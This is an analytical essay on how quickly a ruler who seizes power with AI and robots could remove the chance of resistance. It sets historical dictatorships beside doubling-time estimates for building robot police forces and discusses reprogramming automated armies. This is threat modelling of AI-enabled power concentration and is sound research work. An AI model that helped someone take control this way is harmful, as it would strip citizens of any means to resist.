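Robert Mugabe was 93 and had ruled Zimbabwe for 37 years when the army forced him out in November 2017. Almendron's *What went wrong for Mugabe* explains that this was surprising because a dictator becomes less likely to fall to a coup the longer he has been in power, and dictators over 65 are at lower risk than younger ones. Since the Second World War, 80 dictators had died in office of natural causes.

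The risk could decline because dictators gradually consolidate power, but it would also decline if no dictator became safer and the weak ones simply lost power sooner. Suppose 100 dictators take power. Fifty are weak and have a 50% chance of losing power each year, and fifty are strong and have a 5% chance. About 28 lose power in the first year. After five years about 40 remain, nearly all of them strong, and only about 7% of those lose power in the sixth year. The average risk has dropped by three quarters, even though each dictator's own risk has stayed the same.

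The research on purges has a similar problem. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find that the seven dictators who started with a purge and nothing else lasted less than four years on average, while the 29 who made it their second move lasted 16. Waiting may have helped, but a dictator who purges his officers in his sixth year has already survived that long whether or not it did. A dictator who planned a purge for his sixth year but fell in his third appears in the data as having made no second move.

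Historians' cases are also skewed toward rulers who succeeded. Hitler and the Bolsheviks are famous partly because they consolidated power. Counting only successful rulers leaves out people like the Ghanaian officers of 1972, who had years to consolidate and never managed it. Neither a new ruler nor his opponents can know which group he belongs to. A typical time of two to five years among those who succeeded would therefore be a poor forecast for someone who had just taken power, because many new rulers never become secure.

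Rulers can also look secure when they aren't. Suharto governed Indonesia for more than 30 years before an economic crisis and mass protests forced him to resign in 1998. The Assad family ruled Syria for over half a century and seemed to have won a long civil war, but in late 2024 rebels overthrew the government in less than two weeks. The economist Timur Kuran argues that such surprises are natural in dictatorships because people hide their real opinions. Like the officers in Singh's account, they go along with what everyone else seems to want, so support that looked solid can vanish within weeks once a few people protest openly.

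The end dates in the table therefore mark, at most, the point at which organised opposition had become too weak to have much chance. They can't show that reversal had become impossible, because no past regime has lasted long enough to show that it could never fall from within. The Bolsheviks, for example, had beaten nearly every army that opposed them by late 1922, but in 1991 the leaders of the army and security service that had kept the party in power couldn't count on their own troops to save it.

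## How do the AI-based estimates compare with the historical record?

Even the most secure rulers of the past depended on other people, including Hitler, who on one reasonable dating became secure within eighteen months. The AI arguments concern a ruler who no longer needs other people at all, which is a much stricter standard.

Governments have occasionally made a class of fighters unnecessary. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the example of the samurai, whose swords were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Japan's new government took power in 1868, introduced conscription in 1873 and defeated the last big samurai rebellion in 1877, so the process took about nine years. But the soldiers who replaced the samurai could also refuse orders, and in 1878 some of the government's artillerymen mutinied over pay.

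Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks capable AI and humanoid robots could end the mutual dependence between workers and owners of capital. Military power would no longer depend on population size, and elites would have less reason to support public education or a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility and doesn't estimate how long it would take. Davidson and colleagues make a similar argument, but agreement about the mechanism is little evidence of how quickly it would work.

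### Which jobs would AI make quicker?

The argument that AI would speed up consolidation is strongest for the stage of controlling officials. Davidson told AXRP that leaders who want to remove the checks on their power currently need an ideology or a plausible justification, because many other people have to carry out their policies. AI systems that just followed instructions wouldn't need one. Hadshar told Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that a ruler with a vast AI workforce might be able to get around them completely. The Bolsheviks needed armed men to get money during a bank strike, but a ruler with sufficiently good AI and the right passwords could make the payments the same afternoon. This stage could therefore shrink from months to days even without robots, as long as data centre staff kept working.

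Purging the army is harder to speed up. Dictators who made a purge their second move waited about six years on average, and one likely reason is that officers can fight back. AI might identify disloyal officers sooner, but somebody would still have to arrest them. In Svolik's model, allies restrain a dictator by threatening a coup, and a better list of suspects doesn't remove that threat while those suspects command troops. If the troops are machines, the ruler may be able to remove the threat by changing whose orders they accept. The time saved therefore depends mostly on how much of the army is already automated.

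Strikes fall somewhere in between. AI could replace people who work at computers, but working on power lines and driving lorries would require robots or coached recruits. Rulers can sometimes break a strike quickly without machines, as Chávez did with the Venezuelan oil workers. Carvalho also writes that an AI company that much of the economy relied on could cut off a country or a firm from critical applications, which would be "the equivalent of national strikes". A ruler who controlled such a company could do this to a rebellious city, which might end a strike without replacing any of the strikers but would also damage the economy the ruler was trying to keep running.

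A loyal police force depends most on physical things. Past rulers recruited their police, but robot police would have to be manufactured. In January 1933, Hitler's party already had a paramilitary force of roughly 400,000 men, about six for every 1,000 Germans. Within weeks, the Prussian government made tens of thousands of these men and their allies auxiliary policemen.

Building such a force may also provoke the army. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post from the research group EuroSafeAI, recommends studying "coup-proofing", the methods rulers use to protect themselves from their own armies. A common method is to create a second armed force as a counterweight. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that the risk of a coup attempt rises in the year after a ruler does this, presumably because officers want to act before the new force is ready.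 Generals might react to a robot factory in the same way, and they would have plenty of warning if it took two years to build.

### Whose refusal is enough?

If machines could replace the security forces two years after a seizure of power and the essential workers after seven, the resistance window could last either two years or seven, depending on whether one group's refusal is enough to unseat the rulers.

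If either group can do it alone, the rulers are secure only once they can replace both, so the window lasts until the later date. If resistance succeeds only when soldiers and workers refuse together, the rulers need to replace just one of them, and the window closes at the earlier date. Writing F for the time until machines can replace the security forces and E for the time until they can replace the essential workers:

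window = max(F, E) if either refusal is enough

window = min(F, E) if resistance needs both

Davidson thinks a country would stop functioning if its rulers had automated only the army, which implies the first rule. Myanmar is evidence against that rule, because the mass strikes of 2021 didn't unseat the generals while most soldiers kept obeying. In Ghana, the strikes of 1977 weakened the military government, but its leaders lost power only when other soldiers removed them.

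Soldiers and workers may not be equally powerful, either. Commanders who didn't carry out their orders helped to defeat President Yoon within hours, without a long general strike. If soldiers can unseat a ruler by themselves and workers can't, the window is F, no matter how many electricians the ruler still needs. People then couldn't count on a slow robotics industry to protect them.

Myanmar may be a poor guide to the United States, though. Many people there grow their own food, and the army has its own businesses. A rich country would be disrupted much sooner if the people who run its power grid stayed at home. It also matters that the Myanmar strikers faced human soldiers, some of whom deserted. The evidence doesn't settle which rule would apply after an AI-enabled coup, but it suggests that strikes alone are less reliable than Davidson's remark implies.

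### How many doublings?

For the security forces, we can at least work out how F depends on production. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published forecast. It starts with the 10,000 drones that Davidson guessed might be enough to seize power and ends with a force large enough to police 340 million people. That force would need about 0.8 million machines at ordinary American policing levels, or 6.8 million at the Northern Ireland level.

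If the number of machines grows exponentially, the number of doublings required is

doublings = log<sub>2</sub>(machines needed / machines at the start).

The larger force is 680 times the starting one. Nine doublings multiply a number by 512 and ten multiply it by 1,024, so the answer is between nine and ten, or about 9.4. The smaller force is 78 times the starting one and takes about 6.3 doublings. Multiplying by the doubling time gives F:

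- **12 months:** about 6 to 9 years
- **3 months:** about 19 to 28 months
- **1 month:** about 6 to 9 months

The length of the process depends far more on the doubling time than on the policing level. A policing level that requires almost nine times as many machines makes the process only about 50% longer, while going from monthly to yearly doublings makes it twelve times as long.

Twelve months is the easiest of these doubling times to defend. Denain and Rivière studied how production of tanks, planes, shells and drones changed when wars suddenly raised demand. In the most comparable cases, annual growth multipliers rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The same increase applied to robots would give doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established types such as drones and robotic arms, and 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots. Three months is faster than anything they derive from these cases.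 One month would probably require robots that build robots, directed by AI much better than today's.

With the weekly doublings that Davidson and MacAskill discuss in Forethought's podcast, F would be six to ten weeks, unless natural resources ran short first. They also consider whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in this kind of growth. A new dictator might shorten the doubling time by ignoring planning laws and taking over car plants, but could lengthen it by frightening away engineers and foreign suppliers.

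The calculation also assumes that growth starts on the day of the seizure, but the rulers might first have to wait for factories. Converting car plants would take at least six months, and building new factories would probably take much longer. The wait would matter little if F were nine years, but it could more than double a six-month estimate. Anyone who expects monthly doublings therefore also has to explain why the first factories would be ready so quickly.

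Production figures can make the job look easier than it is. Ukraine began making small attack drones in workshops and reached more than two million a year. Four-legged robots already work in inspection, security and surveillance, and an entry-level model costs about $1,600. At that price, 6.8 million of them would cost about $11 billion, a small sum for the American government. Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 2 to 5 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. But a robot that patrols a street with a camera can't arrest anyone, so the formula is useful only if we count machines that can do the whole job or divide the job between machines and people.

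### What would change the answer?

Every tenfold increase in the starting number removes 3.3 doublings. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with the same range of policing levels throughout.

| Situation at the seizure | Doublings | F at 12 months | F at 3 months | F at 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machines | 6.3–9.4 | 6–9 years | 19–28 months | 6–9 months |
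| 100,000 machines | 3.0–6.1 | 3–6 years | 9–18 months | 3–6 months |
| 1 million machines | 0–2.8 | 0–3 years | 0–8 months | 0–3 months |
| 10,000 machines and 500,000 loyal police | 4.8–9.3 | 5–9 years | 14–28 months | 5–9 months |
| 10,000 machines, each doing the work of five people | 4.0–7.1 | 4–7 years | 12–21 months | 4–7 months |

How much human loyalists help depends on how much policing the country needs. With yearly doublings, half a million loyal police would save the ruler about 18 months if ordinary policing were enough. If the country needed policing at the Northern Ireland level, they would save little more than one month, because the ruler would still need 6.3 million machines. A militia as large as Hitler's, relative to the population, would have about 2.1 million members in the United States, which would be more than enough for ordinary policing without any machines.

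The number of machines per person is harder to guess. Robots that never slept could each replace several officers, as in the last row. If they needed so much charging and repair that the ruler had to keep two for every post, building enough of them would take one more doubling. Sabotage could also slow the process. If the stock would otherwise double each year but saboteurs destroyed a fifth of it, the doubling time would rise to almost 18 months, and the longest estimate in the table would rise from 9 years to 14.

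### When the army is already automated

If the ruler starts with as many loyal machines as the job requires, the ratio in the formula is one and the number of doublings is zero. Someone who seizes power with a nearly automated army can therefore skip the slow step of building the machines, which the previous government has already paid for, while a group with a few thousand drones would still have to go through it.

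Davidson expects countries to reach that point eventually. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that human soldiers will be slower, less precise and less intelligent than the alternatives, so armies will have to replace them "at every step of the chain" to stay competitive. He wasn't sure how quickly this would happen, but thought rivalry with China could make governments rush.

The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty. Suppose machines have replaced them one for one, can also do police work, and all obey the new ruler. That would be enough for ordinary policing, and the force would need to double another 2.4 times to reach the highest level. If only 10% obey the ruler and the rest stay inactive, which Davidson thinks could be enough for a coup, the ruler starts with 130,000 machines and needs 2.6 doublings for ordinary policing or 5.7 for the highest level. If the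 force doubled every year, that would take roughly three to six years. However, the ruler might not have to build more machines, because the other 90% already exist. Changing their instructions could take days if the ruler had the technical access and the machines had no safeguards against it.

When F is close to zero, the length of the window for resistance depends on whether strikes alone can unseat the rulers. If they can, the window lasts as long as the economy needs workers, which could be ten years on Cotra's forecast and far longer on Lee's. If they can't, it closes on the day of the coup. Two people who agree about automation could therefore give estimates that differ by decades.

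### Beside the historical range

The historical cases ranged from six or eighteen months in Germany to about twelve years in Venezuela. With monthly doublings, F would be near the bottom of that range. With doublings every three months, it would be roughly eighteen months, the longer German figure, or a little more. With yearly doublings, it would be longer than the almost five years the Bolsheviks needed.

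A ruler with slow robot factories would not necessarily take longer to become secure than Lenin did, because they could still do everything that past rulers did, such as promoting loyal officers, recruiting a militia and frightening officials into staying at their desks. If the robots were going to take nine years, a sensible dictator would rely on people in the meantime, and the historical range would be a better guide than the AI-based estimates to when organised opposition collapsed.

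Resistance would probably remain possible for about as long as in past cases if the group seized power with few machines and production grew at wartime rates. Small gains from AI might still shorten that period, since AI could do the work of striking clerks and help to find opponents. The period would be clearly shorter if the army was already automated and strikes couldn't bring down the government, or if machines could also run the economy. Very short doubling times for production could have the same effect, but only if the factories were ready and the ruler survived the first few months.

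The window could also be longer than any in the table of historical cases if the economy needs human workers for decades and either refusal alone is enough. As in China today, people wouldn't necessarily have a good chance of winning for all that time.

### Security that other people could take back

A ruler who consolidates power quickly by keeping the state's existing employees, as Hitler did, risks having them change sides later. Ghana's officers faced the same risk. Davidson told AXRP that military personnel are "continuous with the rest of society", so they notice when a government is failing and unpopular.

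*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The data cover 4,587 country-years, or about 16 years per regime, though this understates how long regimes lasted because some began before 1946 or continued after 2010. Iran's monarchy survived from 1925 to 1979, through a succession from father to son, and still fell to mass protests. In Tunisia, Ben Ali fled in January 2011 after weeks of protests, and soldiers and civilians who had supported him then helped move the country towards democracy.

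A fully automated regime would have no such supporters to lose, but a ruler has to stay in power long enough to build one. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* finds that, on average, leaders who came to power in a coup lasted about 5.4 years, while leaders who carried out a self-coup lasted about 10.8 years after it. These figures give a rough idea of how much time each kind of ruler might have. They don't show that self-coups make rulers safer, because someone who is already head of government may have had years to appoint allies.

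With yearly doublings, the average coup leader would lose power before building even the smaller police force, but the average self-coup leader would have time to build the larger one. With doublings every three months, both would finish years before losing power. The ruler would then need people's loyalty only until the force was built, whereas Ben Ali needed it for all 23 years of his rule.

Removing the ruler halfway through might not stop the project either. Geddes and colleagues find that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. When extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over and the Egyptian regime survived. If a ruler were killed four years into a robot programme, the successor would inherit the factories and every machine made so far.
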